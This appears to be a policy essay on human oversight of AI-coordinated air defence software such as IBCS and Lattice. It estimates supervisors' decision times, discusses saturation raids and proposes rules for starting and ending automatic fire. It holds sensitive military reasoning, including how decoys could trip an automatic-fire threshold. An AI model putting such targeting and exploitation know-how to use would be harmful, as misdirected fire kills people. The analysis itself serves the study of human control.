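The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman, is the closest thing the U.S. Army has to an AI supervisor for large air defences. Older batteries had to use their own radars with their own launchers. IBCS connects Patriot radars and launchers, Sentinel radars and engagement operations centres in one network, and the Army is adding newer sensors and weapons. According to Williams, it determines the most effective weapon for each threat and saves advanced interceptors for the most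 dangerous targets, which is weapon-target assignment on a large scale. If part of the network fails, the data automatically takes another route.

Sources are less clear about who fires. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the centres as places where soldiers "monitor and direct" both the sensors and the engagements. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* likewise describes decision support on which weapons to use, and reports that Northrop Grumman wants to improve the system's AI. Williams, technical director of the Army office responsible for IBCS, writes that when a sensor detects an enemy launch, the data can go to weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". This arrangement, which the Army has prototyped in tests, covers strikes on the launch site as well as defence. It seems that IBCS now mainly makes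 recommendations and carries out soldiers' orders, and that its designers want it to be able to do more.

IBCS works, at least on a small scale. On October 2, 2025, soldiers at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico used it to track, identify and shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missile targets, each with the first interceptor. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, calls this the culmination of the system's follow-on operational test. But in March 2026 DOT&E reported that problems with the simulation tools had delayed the test's start, and that the remaining problems had forced a retest. The simulations were meant to provide a realistic threat environment, which a flight test with two targets can't. DOT&E had assessed the system in a classified report in March 2023, and planned to put its updated findings in another classified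 report. So there is little public evidence on how IBCS performs in a mass attack, or how often it mislabels a friendly aircraft.

The Army also wants fewer soldiers in the centres. Major General Frank Lozano, then head of its missile and space programmes, told a conference in Washington in October 2025 that AI-enabled fire control, and "even minimal manning in some of these engagement operations centers", would be key to winning future fights. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025), the original report of these remarks, adds that the technology was nowhere near ready, because the language models of the time could not reason about space or follow events in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. That assessment is now more than a year old. Lozano said that there could still be a human in the loop, "or however you want to look at it", which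 suggests that even senior officers use these terms loosely.

Lozano had described the method more precisely that March, in an interview for Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defence for the United States. The Army would first list what people do at every terminal in a fire control centre and at every launcher. It would then identify the data behind each action, write down how the data should lead to a decision, and code algorithms to make that decision. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to return the decision to a person.

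Trigger points are a good idea, but their reliability depends on where engineers put them. If they are part of the program that assigns targets, a fault in that program could disable them too, whereas a separate fixed limit would keep working. The trigger also needs sound data, because a rule that sends doubtful identifications to a person will not catch an object that the classifier has confidently mislabelled. A person who has watched the software run for hours in a nearly empty centre may also need time to understand the situation before deciding anything. Defense One also mentions the difficulty of bringing human decision-makers up to speed.

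### Lattice

Lattice, a software platform from Anduril, connects sensors and weapons from different suppliers. The U.S. military has quickly adopted it for defense against small drones. In November 2025, Anduril announced that the Army had picked Lattice for a mobile version of IBCS. According to the company's release, the new system will merge sensor data, automate fire control and let a single operator handle several threats at once. It is unclear from the release whether the operator would approve every shot or only watch for mistakes.

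DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) also gives the company's results from a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Within hours, Lattice connected to a sensor and a weapon that Anduril had not known about beforehand, and the system shot down four targets out of four. The sample is small, and a defence that hit only half its targets would still score four out of four about once in sixteen tries. The figure also counts only hits on real targets and does not measure false engagements.

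Since then the contracts have grown. In March 2026, a joint task force against drones chose Lattice as its common command software (UAS Magazine, *JIATF-401 selects Lattice as enterprise tactical command and control platform for C-UAS*, 2026). Unmanned Airspace values the order at $87 million and lists detection, tracking, classification and engagement among the functions Lattice will support. US Northern Command, which defends North America, used Lattice in a counter-drone exercise that September (Vincent, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*, 2026). In October the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which runs on Lattice. I Corps will be the first of the additional units to receive it (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).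 Because this programme is a general command network rather than an air defence system, the contract's size is evidence of Lattice's spread but not of how often it controls fire.

### Maven Smart System and Delta

Maven Smart System is American software for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme and in effect the basis of the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that Maven shows commanders a shared intelligence picture, but that engineers did not build it to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time. Maven helps people find targets, and by that description it does not supervise automatic defensive fire.

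Delta is Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers created it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. As units asked for more, it gained friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis, secure messages, and a way to keep the country's roughly 400 types of drone from interfering with one another. It takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that it joins every drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in one network.

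People can still control the firing of weapons that are joined in a network. In the typical Ukrainian drone strike that CSIS describes, a commander decides whether to engage and a pilot flies each drone. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the software's role to grow, but the system he describes is still a recommender. In an interview for *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), he predicted that the advantage would go to the side whose system has more data, interprets it better and proposes solutions.

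CSIS is less convincing on Lattice. It says the software solves the coordination problem only for Anduril's own drones, but the Army and the joint task force chose Lattice to connect other companies' equipment.

### Should coordinating software count as a weapon?

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat coordinating software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets alone, and officials have tended to apply this to the drone or missile that strikes the target. But the coordinating software may be what merges the sensor data, selects the target and commands a drone to attack. CSIS therefore proposes a definition that covers any agent able to select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. It adds that the White House memorandum ordering the directive's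 revision requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems as well as the munitions they direct.

The argument is persuasive for air defence. An older system such as Aegis came with its radars, computers and launchers as one package, so a review of the weapon covered the software. The Army can now buy a launcher from one company and coordinating software from another. The launcher fires only on command, and the software issues the commands. Neither looks like an autonomous weapon on its own, but together they may fire without anyone's approval.

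The hardest problem for the proposal is deciding what a reviewer would be approving. Officials can test a missile in a known configuration, but coordinating software changes every time somebody connects a new sensor or weapon, which took only hours in the Yuma trial. Reviewers can't keep up if each connection counts as a new autonomous weapon, but if they approve the software just once, they are approving it for weapons they have never seen. CSIS makes this worse by suggesting that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That could include Maven and Delta, since a commander may order a strike based on what they display. Senior officials would then spend their time reviewing maps and databases instead of the few programs that can open fire.

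A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The Pentagon could count the software and its connected weapons as one autonomous weapon whenever the software can send a launcher an order that no person has approved. Software that only recommends firing would fall outside the rule until somebody changed its settings to let it send such orders. Reviewers would still have to decide which new connections require new tests, though a new type of weapon or classifier surely would. The directive arguably covers this case already, since its definition concerns function, not hardware. If so, the revision would only need to make that explicit.

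### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who buy and run such systems. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Officials aim to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, although Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law passes in time, according to the memo. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component.

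The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which could give it some influence over the software that coordinates drones, including drones that intercept other drones. The mission statement does not include air and missile defence, so IBCS may well stay with the Army.

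## How many seconds a person has

A supervisor needs time to veto a bad shot, and for any particular threat it is possible to estimate how much. Tempo, in this sense, is the time left for a person to decide. It equals the time until the threat reaches the last point where an interception is still useful, minus the interceptor's flight time to that point, minus the time the computers need to build a track, classify it and work out a shot:

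T = (D − d) / v − f − p

Here D is the distance at which the radar first detects the threat, d is the distance of the last useful interception, v is the threat's speed, f is the interceptor's flight time and p is the processing time. If T is zero or less, waiting for a person means missing that interception.

### A missile five metres above the sea

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 kilometres away, allowing for the slight downward bend of radar waves in air. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 10 kilometres away, the interceptor takes 11 seconds to get there, and processing takes 10 seconds. All these inputs are invented.

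| Threat and radar | First seen at | Time to reach 10 km | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, ship's radar | 27.6 km | 59 s | 38 s |
| Missile at 850 m/s, ship's radar | 27.6 km | 21 s | None |
| Missile at 850 m/s, airborne radar | 100 km | 106 s | 85 s |
| Drone at 50 m/s, ship's radar | 27.6 km | 353 s | 332 s |

The first missile flies a little below the speed of sound and the second at about two and a half times that speed. Even a fully automatic ship responds a fraction of a second too late to stop the faster one. The drone, flying at the same height, leaves a person more than five minutes.

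A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres. The table uses 100 kilometres because a small missile may not show up at the full distance. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) notes that raising the radar extends its horizon but does not strengthen a missile's weak reflection. To use such a radar, the ship also needs an aircraft on station and a working data link to it.

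Some of the inputs are choices. If the captain accepts an interception at 5 kilometres and the interceptor's flight time halves, a person gets about 11 seconds against the faster missile. This increases the risk of damage, since debris from a very close interception can hit the ship, as Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993).

A captain who wants time for a second shot has less time to decide on the first. Suppose the crew facing the slower missile needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, and wants time for another shot before the missile reaches 10 kilometres. The time to decide then falls from 38 seconds to about 17. A person who deliberates for 30 seconds can still fire, but has no time for a second attempt. According to the National Research Council, as time runs short, a ship goes from firing, checking and firing again to launching two interceptors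 together, then to a single shot, and finally to none.

The formula slightly underestimates the time a person has, because it assumes each step starts when the last one ends. A supervisor can begin studying a track while the computers are still refining it. If the crew can also destroy an interceptor in flight, they can still veto the shot for part of those 11 seconds after launch. A supervisor might then have time to call off a shot at the faster missile, even without enough time to approve it before launch.

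### What crews and researchers report

The best public figures for ballistic missiles come from American destroyers in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began firing them at ships in late 2023. In a CBS television report, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason said that his crew saw them when they were one to two minutes away, or 50 to 100 miles at that speed. He had 9 to 15 seconds to decide. The formula would predict this large gap between warning time and decision time, since tracking and the interceptor's flight use up much of the warning.

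The commander of the USS Carney gave a similar range, 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). His figure seems to cover more work, including deciding whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and making sure that no sailors were out on deck. Both officers were giving reporters estimates from experience, but these are still good evidence that trained crews can make some kind of decision in about ten seconds. It is harder to say how good that decision is. The Carney's commander said he needed "100% confidence" in his officers, watch teams and systems, which suggests that he mostly accepted their picture of the attack.

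Cruise missiles can leave more time or almost none, depending on when the crew sees them. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that one came within a mile of the USS Gravely before the ship's close-in gun shot it down. Destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 metres a second is about 43 seconds from impact at eight miles and about 5 seconds at one mile.

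Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Most ground-based radars can't detect them until late in flight, which leaves minimal time to launch interceptors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But a hypersonic glider, which a rocket carries up before it glides to its target, is no faster than a ballistic warhead, and the United States would probably detect the launch (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The defence can't predict the glider's path. Tracy and Wright, in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated that gliders cross intercontinental distances more slowly than ballistic missiles flown on low, flattened paths, and that existing satellites can see gliders for most of the flight. So a commander may know for many minutes that a glider is coming and learn only near the end what it is going to hit. None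 of these works gives a decision time in seconds.

Neither destroyer commander gave a decision time for drones. The Carney's commander said some targets were predictable enough to engage with the ship's five-inch gun, which helped save missiles. The calculation above is probably a fair guide for a slow drone, but a radar may not pick out a small one until it is much closer than the horizon.

### Emil Michael's 90 seconds

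In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used a figure of 90 seconds to argue that some defences have to be autonomous, while describing a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He used the figure in more than one way. In his interview with Pirate Wires (2026), 90 seconds was the time to act against a barrage of hypersonic missiles, and also the time for an orbiting interceptor in the planned Golden Dome to see, target and shoot a missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he said on a podcast that the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

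The orbital version is the most plausible. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes a constellation that does not yet exist. Its interceptors would hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning, so the missile's burn time sets the limit, and whether it later glides at hypersonic speed hardly matters.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines two North Korean missiles. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, sensors would need about 45 seconds after launch to produce a firing solution, an estimate of the missile's path good enough to aim an interceptor. In the study's space-based case, the interceptor would have to hit the missile within 165 seconds of launch, or 145 to protect Alaska as well, which leaves 100 to 120 seconds. For the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, the times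 are 65 and 285 seconds, which leaves 220. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that the missiles in China's new silos burn for about 190 seconds, and allows 15 to 45 seconds before an interceptor can fire. Ninety seconds is therefore a reasonable round number for a fast-burning missile and somewhat short for a Chinese one.

Any time a person takes to deliberate reduces the time the interceptor has to fly. At 4 kilometres a second, an interceptor that launches immediately can cover roughly 360 kilometres within 90 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to speed up. If someone deliberates for 30 seconds first, it covers only 240 kilometres, and the area it can protect falls by more than half.

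A human decision is possible, but it requires more interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit if they fire almost automatically, and 500 if people get 30 seconds to decide. The numbers rise to 1,600 and 3,600 for one Hwasong-18, and to about 16,000 and 36,000 for ten launched together. At $1.3 million each, which Stein and colleagues call an extremely low estimate, the extra 20,000 interceptors would cost $26 billion excluding launch costs, and about a fifth would need replacing every year. A government might well refuse to pay that for 30 seconds of decision time. It would then be choosing automatic fire because of the expense, even though a human could make the decision.

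Michael's supporting reasons are weaker than his number. He said putting people in space to take the shot was impractical, but an operator on the ground could send the order by radio, with a signal delay of a small fraction of a second. According to SecurityWeek, he also called autonomous fire low risk because it would happen in space, against something that was already attacking. That assumes the defence already knows what the object is. With only 15 seconds between launch and firing, Stein and colleagues see "functionally no decision time" and a danger of shooting at peaceful space launches or research rockets. Firing in space could also have consequences on Earth. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would take place over China, and the American Physical Society warns that firing by mistake could be very serious. Even a successful hit might leave a live warhead to fall short of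 its target, in China, Russia or Canada.

### The argument from speed

Michael's case is one version of a general argument for human-on-the-loop defence. The argument is that attacks move faster than people can decide, holding fire gets people killed, and the machine makes mistakes rarely enough to be trusted, so the system should fire unless somebody stops it.

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, makes the usual point about speed, that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". This is true, but it doesn't settle whether fire should be automatic, because a person only has to be fast enough for the threat. Ten seconds was enough for some decision on the USS Mason. In the worked example, people have ample time for the drone, a fair amount for the slower missile and none for the faster one. Speed is a reason for automatic fire against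 particular threats seen by particular radars, but not for leaving a whole ship or battery in automatic mode because one of those threats might appear.

Judging whether to stop a shot takes about as long as judging whether to approve it. At the highest speeds, the argument from speed therefore supports taking the human out of the loop, unless the crew can recall the interceptor. At moderate speeds, it supports a veto mainly as a safeguard against a supervisor who answers late.

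Holding fire often leads to deaths, but not always. Iron Dome already doesn't fire at rockets that are predicted to land in open ground. A ship may be able to jam or deceive an incoming missile, and the National Research Council notes that a cruise missile with damaged guidance may miss even if nobody destroys it. On land, passive defences such as shelters, alarms and spreading out aircraft reduce the damage a missile can do. These measures don't replace interceptors, since a warship can't move its crew to a shelter in 20 seconds and a city can't disperse. But they make waiting less dangerous, and commanders can arrange many of them before an attack.

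The claim that the machine errs rarely enough has the least public evidence behind it, and short timelines make it harder to believe. The American Physical Society defines decision time as the time to check whether a detection is a long-range missile, some other missile or a trick, to resolve doubts about the defence's own condition, and to improve the estimate of the path. Removing those seconds takes away the person's chance to catch an error and also gives the classifier less data, so the engagements with the least human supervision may also have the least reliable classifications. Advocates can fairly answer that some fast threats, such as ballistic missiles on a steep arc, are easy to recognise, but they have to show this for each type of target.

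Earlier warning is the best practical reply to the argument because it gives a person more time. In the example, the airborne radar increased the time available from zero to 85 seconds. But earlier warning costs money and doesn't always help. Satellites can detect a glider's launch without showing whether a particular ship is the target.

Many threats are also slow enough for a person to approve each shot. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer that operators give consent, even against hypersonic weapons, unless the time available is close to zero. They argue that people who must agree to each action stay more engaged than people who only watch for exceptions. They propose experiments but report no results. A crew could follow their advice by letting the ship fire automatically only at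 objects above a set speed. In the worked example, a person has at least 15 seconds to respond to anything slower than about 490 metres a second. With that speed as the threshold, the ship would still need approval to fire at drones and at missiles below the speed of sound. It also couldn't automatically shoot down an airliner, since none flies nearly that fast, provided that the radar measures the speed correctly. This works for one threat at a time. If several came at once, the supervisor would have to divide the available time among them.

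### Rules written before the attack

When nobody has time to decide during an attack, people decide beforehand. Ousborne recommended this in 1993, proposing that operators manage a ship's weapons "with preestablished doctrine rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time". Preparing early also lets a crew consider questions that it could not consider in 15 seconds. In the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale came under Houthi attack, its crew exchanged data with a headquarters ashore at least three times to adjust the radar and tactics, as Defense One (2025) reported.

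Computer security has the same problem with time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person define in advance what software may do at machine speed, and that everything else wait for approval or be forbidden. The permitted actions must be reversible, as when a defender can reconnect a computer that software has wrongly cut off from the network. Nobody can reverse a hit on an aircraft, so the firing limits of an air defence need to be much narrower than the comparison suggests. Reversibility is still a useful condition before launch, when software can freely turn a radar, sound an alarm or point a launcher. Doing so early may save seconds for the person who decides whether to fire.

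A commander can write an engagement rule carefully in advance, but without knowing what will happen. Suppose a commander spends an hour at noon deciding that the ship may automatically engage any fast, low object from the north. At three o'clock, a friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft and a dead radio returns by that route. The commander would have exempted this aircraft, but could not have known about it at noon. By three, the supervisor may have heard about the damaged aircraft, but has perhaps ten seconds, rather than an hour, to connect that report with a symbol on a screen.

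A commander who authorises automatic fire at noon also makes a different kind of decision from one who looks at a particular aircraft and decides to fire. The first accepts a general risk of hitting friendly aircraft in order to protect the ship, which can be reasonable. Commanders can reduce this difference by letting the authorisation expire after a short period and requiring someone to renew it when friendly flights change or a new kind of aircraft enters the area. Each renewal bases the judgement on more recent information, but it also takes the attention of a crew that may be about to come under attack, which limits how often commanders can ask for it.

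## Mass attacks and the switch to automatic fire

In a saturation attack, more threats arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. A supervisor may have plenty of time to judge any one of them but not all of them, whereas a single very fast missile may leave no time for anyone to judge it. Earlier warning helps in both cases. Against many slower threats, a defence can also add supervisors, or let the software fire at the clearest targets while people deal with the doubtful ones.

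### Thirty missiles and one supervisor

In the earlier worked example, the supervisor had 38 seconds to decide about a missile flying a little below the speed of sound. Suppose it takes 8 seconds to judge one track, and 30 such missiles cross the horizon together. The supervisor can check only four in that time, leaving 26. If every shot needs approval, the ship doesn't fire at those 26. In automatic mode it can, but without a human having checked them. The supervisor can still stop all fire at once, but can't tell whether any of the 26 tracks has been misidentified.

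The spacing of a raid matters as much as its size. One supervisor can check up to 19 of the same missiles if they appear four seconds apart, and all of them if they appear eight seconds apart. Speed matters too. The same ship had 332 seconds to decide about a drone flying at 50 metres a second, which is enough time for 41 checks. Thirty of those drones arriving together would therefore not overwhelm the supervisor. If jet engines triple the drones' speed, the time falls to about 96 seconds and the number of checks to 12.

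Eight supervisors could cover all 30 missiles, provided the software divided the tracks among them. Choosing the checks better would improve oversight without adding supervisors. If one of the 30 tracks classified as missiles is a friendly jet, a supervisor who checks four tracks at random has a 13% chance of checking the jet. If the software lists the five tracks with the least certain classifications and the jet is among them, a supervisor who checks four of the five has an 80% chance. This method fails if the classifier has mislabelled the jet with high confidence.

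### Launchers and ammunition

Automatic fire removes the wait for a supervisor's approval, but the launchers may still be too slow. Suppose the ship can launch one interceptor every three seconds. In 38 seconds it can launch 13, enough to engage nine more missiles than a supervisor could have approved. The other 17 get past these interceptors in either mode. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, it can engage only six, two more than with human approval. A ship with slow launchers therefore gains little by giving up the supervisor's checks.

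Ammunition sets another limit. A ship that carries 40 interceptors and fires two at each target can engage 20 targets, whether they are missiles or decoys. Ukraine has met this limit. After a Russian raid on 20 November 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the defence had shot down 79 cruise missiles, but that its results against ballistic missiles depended on how many interceptors Ukraine's partners supplied, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia uses missiles with cluster warheads in mass attack on Ukraine* (2026).

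Attackers can use cheap drones to run down a defender's stock of interceptors. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design that Russia now builds, and 222 Russian cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025. Arab News' *Zelensky* reports that during a raid the following May, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was sending drones to overwhelm the air defences and warned that missiles would follow. A battery that automatically fired its best interceptors at the drones would have fewer left for the missiles.

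### The raids of 2024 to 2026

By the Israeli military's count, Iran fired about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April 2024. It fired around 180 ballistic missiles that October, and more than 500 during the twelve-day war of June 2025. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, it also fired at the Gulf states. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) gives the United Arab Emirates' (UAE) figures for the first day, and *Iran's drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (Al Arabiya, 2026) gives the country's totals five days into the war.

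Russia is using more drones in its raids on Ukraine. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) reports the air force's count for 24 March. In May, Russia launched 1,567 drones over two days and killed at least 22 civilians (Harmash and Kovalenko, 2026, *Russia pounds Ukraine in heaviest wartime drone attack over two days*). GMA News' article of the same title also gives the number of weapons the defence shot down on the second night. The table's November figures come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026).

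| Attack | Launched or detected | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 28 February 2026 | 137 ballistic missiles, 209 drones | 132 ballistic missiles, 195 drones |
| UAE, 28 February to 4 March 2026 | 189 ballistic missiles, 941 drones, 8 cruise missiles | 175 ballistic missiles, 876 drones, 8 cruise missiles |
| Ukraine, 24 hours to the evening of 24 March 2026 | 948 drones | 906 drones |
| Ukraine, night of 13 May 2026 | More than 670 drones, 56 missiles | 652 drones, 41 missiles |
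| Ukraine, night of 6 November 2026 | 172 drones, 137 of them jet-powered | 149 drones |

These totals show how big the raids were, but not whether any supervisor faced more drones than they could check. On 24 March, Ukraine faced 556 drones in nine hours of daylight and stopped 541. That is about one drone a minute nationwide, and a supervisor who needs 8 seconds per drone could in theory check seven a minute. The drones certainly didn't arrive that evenly, and many crews shared the work. Some crews may have had ten drones on their screens at once while others had none. To check this, an analyst would need the arrival times at each battery, which the published counts leave out.

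Jet drones leave crews less time. On one night in early December 2026, 52 of the 77 drones Russia sent were jet drones, and air force data suggested that Ukraine had stopped a smaller share of them than of other drones for the third night running (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). That fits the arithmetic above, although faster drones are also harder to hit.

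The governments that publish these figures have an interest in looking well defended. Russia's defence ministry reports only the drones it intercepts, as Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) points out, so its numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate. The Ukrainian totals are better because they include drones that got through, but the air force counts drones as "stopped" by several methods, including jamming that sent them astray without anyone firing at them. The Gulf figures can be partly checked against outside reporting. The Associated Press found that more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

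### How much of this fire was automatic

None of the counts include which firing mode the crews used. Some of the 132 interceptions on the first day were probably automatic, but this is only a guess based on the UAE's equipment. The country operates Patriot and THAAD, both of which can engage ballistic missiles automatically.

There is better evidence that people still make most decisions about drones. Grigoraș and Mușat's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* describes current command systems for drone defence as manual. Operators examine every radar track and activate a weapon against each hostile one, even on the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense system. Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day* (2026) reports that interceptor drones bring down a significant part of the Shaheds that attack Ukrainian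 cities. A pilot has usually flown each interceptor.

If so, Ukraine stopped more than nine in ten drones in the largest raids against it mostly without automatic fire, by using many crews at the same time. This weakens the claim that a mass attack always requires automatic fire, at least when the threats are slow and the defender has enough trained people. A warship can't use this approach because it carries only one crew.

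The public record does not show who switched on automatic modes, for how long, or how many false engagements followed, and these facts would matter most for judging the modes. The official tables list the number of enemy weapons launched and stopped, but not the number of shots fired at friendly aircraft, birds or no real target.

### What people control when they can't check each target

Once a supervisor can't check every target, human control consists mostly of the firing limits and the power to stop everything. The examples below are invented settings for a drone raid.

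| Control | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Automatic fire only at attack drones and cruise missiles | The software mislabels an aircraft |
| Speed and height bounds | Only below 3,000 metres and 200 metres a second | Helicopters, light aircraft and landing airliners also fit |
| Protected corridors | No automatic fire on the airport's approach path | Attackers send drones along it, or an aircraft strays outside |
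| Expiry time | Automatic mode ends after 20 minutes unless a commander renews it | It lapses in the middle of an attack, or renewal becomes a habit |
| Ammunition reserve | The last ten interceptors need approval | The defence holds back interceptors that it needed |
| General cease-fire | One control stops all launches | It also stops fire at real threats, and missiles in flight may continue |

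The ammunition reserve saves missiles and also limits how many engagements automatic mode can make. With 40 interceptors, two for each target and a reserve of ten, the maximum is 15, even if the software has mislabelled every object. The other limits depend on measurements or labels that may be wrong, so a commander estimating the worst that automatic fire could do should start with the number of missiles available to it.

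A person can still decide to fire at a target that is excluded from automatic fire. Army Recognition's *What Iran has fired at Gulf states since U.S. Operation Epic Fury* reports that Qatar detected two piloted Su-24 strike aircraft along with Iranian missiles and drones, and stopped them before they attacked. A rule against automatic fire at piloted aircraft would have sent both aircraft to a supervisor, taking up 16 seconds at 8 seconds each. That seems a good use of the supervisor's time, since a mistake about a piloted aircraft kills its crew.

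### Three ways to begin automatic fire

The simplest way to switch to automatic fire is for a commander to order it. The commander is then clearly responsible, and can take account of information the software doesn't have, such as a rescue flight due in ten minutes. The drawback is delay. If the commander takes 20 of the 38 seconds to give the order, the launchers can fire only seven interceptors in the time left, instead of 13. A commander who fears giving the order too late may turn on automatic fire at dusk and leave it on until morning.

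Alternatively, the AI supervisor can recommend the switch and wait for an officer to accept. The software can detect more readily than a busy officer that tracks are appearing faster than anyone can check them. But the officer has to judge the recommendation within seconds, using a picture produced by the same software. An officer who refuses also takes the blame if the raid turns out to be real.

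The AI supervisor could also make the switch itself when the attack crosses a threshold. A natural threshold is the point at which the checks would take longer than the time available. With 8 seconds per check and 38 seconds available, that point comes at the fifth simultaneous threat. This is the fastest method and the easiest to exploit. An enemy who learns the threshold can trigger automatic fire by sending five cheap decoys, perhaps to empty the launchers before the real attack or while friendly jets are returning to base. Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, but an attacker can probe for it by watching how the defence responds to small raids.

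How to switch to automatic fire depends on the time available. If a drone raid gives several minutes' warning, a commander has time to order the switch, so there is little reason to let software make it. For a salvo of fast missiles, a commander could authorize the software beforehand to make the switch during a limited period. The software could then begin automatic fire when the threshold was crossed, but only at objects too fast to be airliners, with an alarm and a button to cancel. Decoys could still trigger automatic fire, but the attacker would have to use up decoys that fly as fast as missiles, and these are not cheap.

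Grigoraș and Mușat instead want people to keep authority over identification while software chooses the weapon and carries out the engagement. This would relieve operators of much of their work and keep a human in the loop, since a person would still confirm each hostile track. But the 8-second check would remain, so the arrangement would not help much against 30 missiles at once. They also suggest that full autonomy may be viable when the risk of using the weapon is minimal or the threat is severe. The first condition is sensible, but the second is dangerous on its own because a severe raid over a busy airport would meet it.

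### Ending automatic fire

The rules for ending automatic fire can be looser than the rules for starting it, because ending it restores a check. Any supervisor at the console should be able to end it without asking a superior. The software should also return to requiring approval when the time expires, the stock falls to the reserve, or a sensor fails, and it should never extend the period of automatic fire by itself.

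It is hard to tell when a raid is over. In the attack of 20 November 2026, Russia launched several groups of missiles with pauses of 20 to 30 minutes between them, which Zelenskyy said was meant to catch firefighters and repair crews. A defence that stood down after ten quiet minutes would have done so before the next group arrived, but staying in automatic mode through each pause would have endangered Ukrainian pilots. F-16s, Mirages and MiGs were up that day hunting cruise missiles, and some of them would have been coming home to refuel during the lulls. Requiring approval has little downside when few objects are in the sky, so the safer course in a pause is to return to it while the crew stays at its consoles, ready to switch back to automatic mode.

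An order to fire automatically "until the raid is over" can also last much longer than the commander expects. During the May attack, a member of Ukraine's Officers' Union told the Kyiv Post that drones had been coming in waves for more than 30 hours (*Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*). Several shifts would have inherited such an order without having made the decision.

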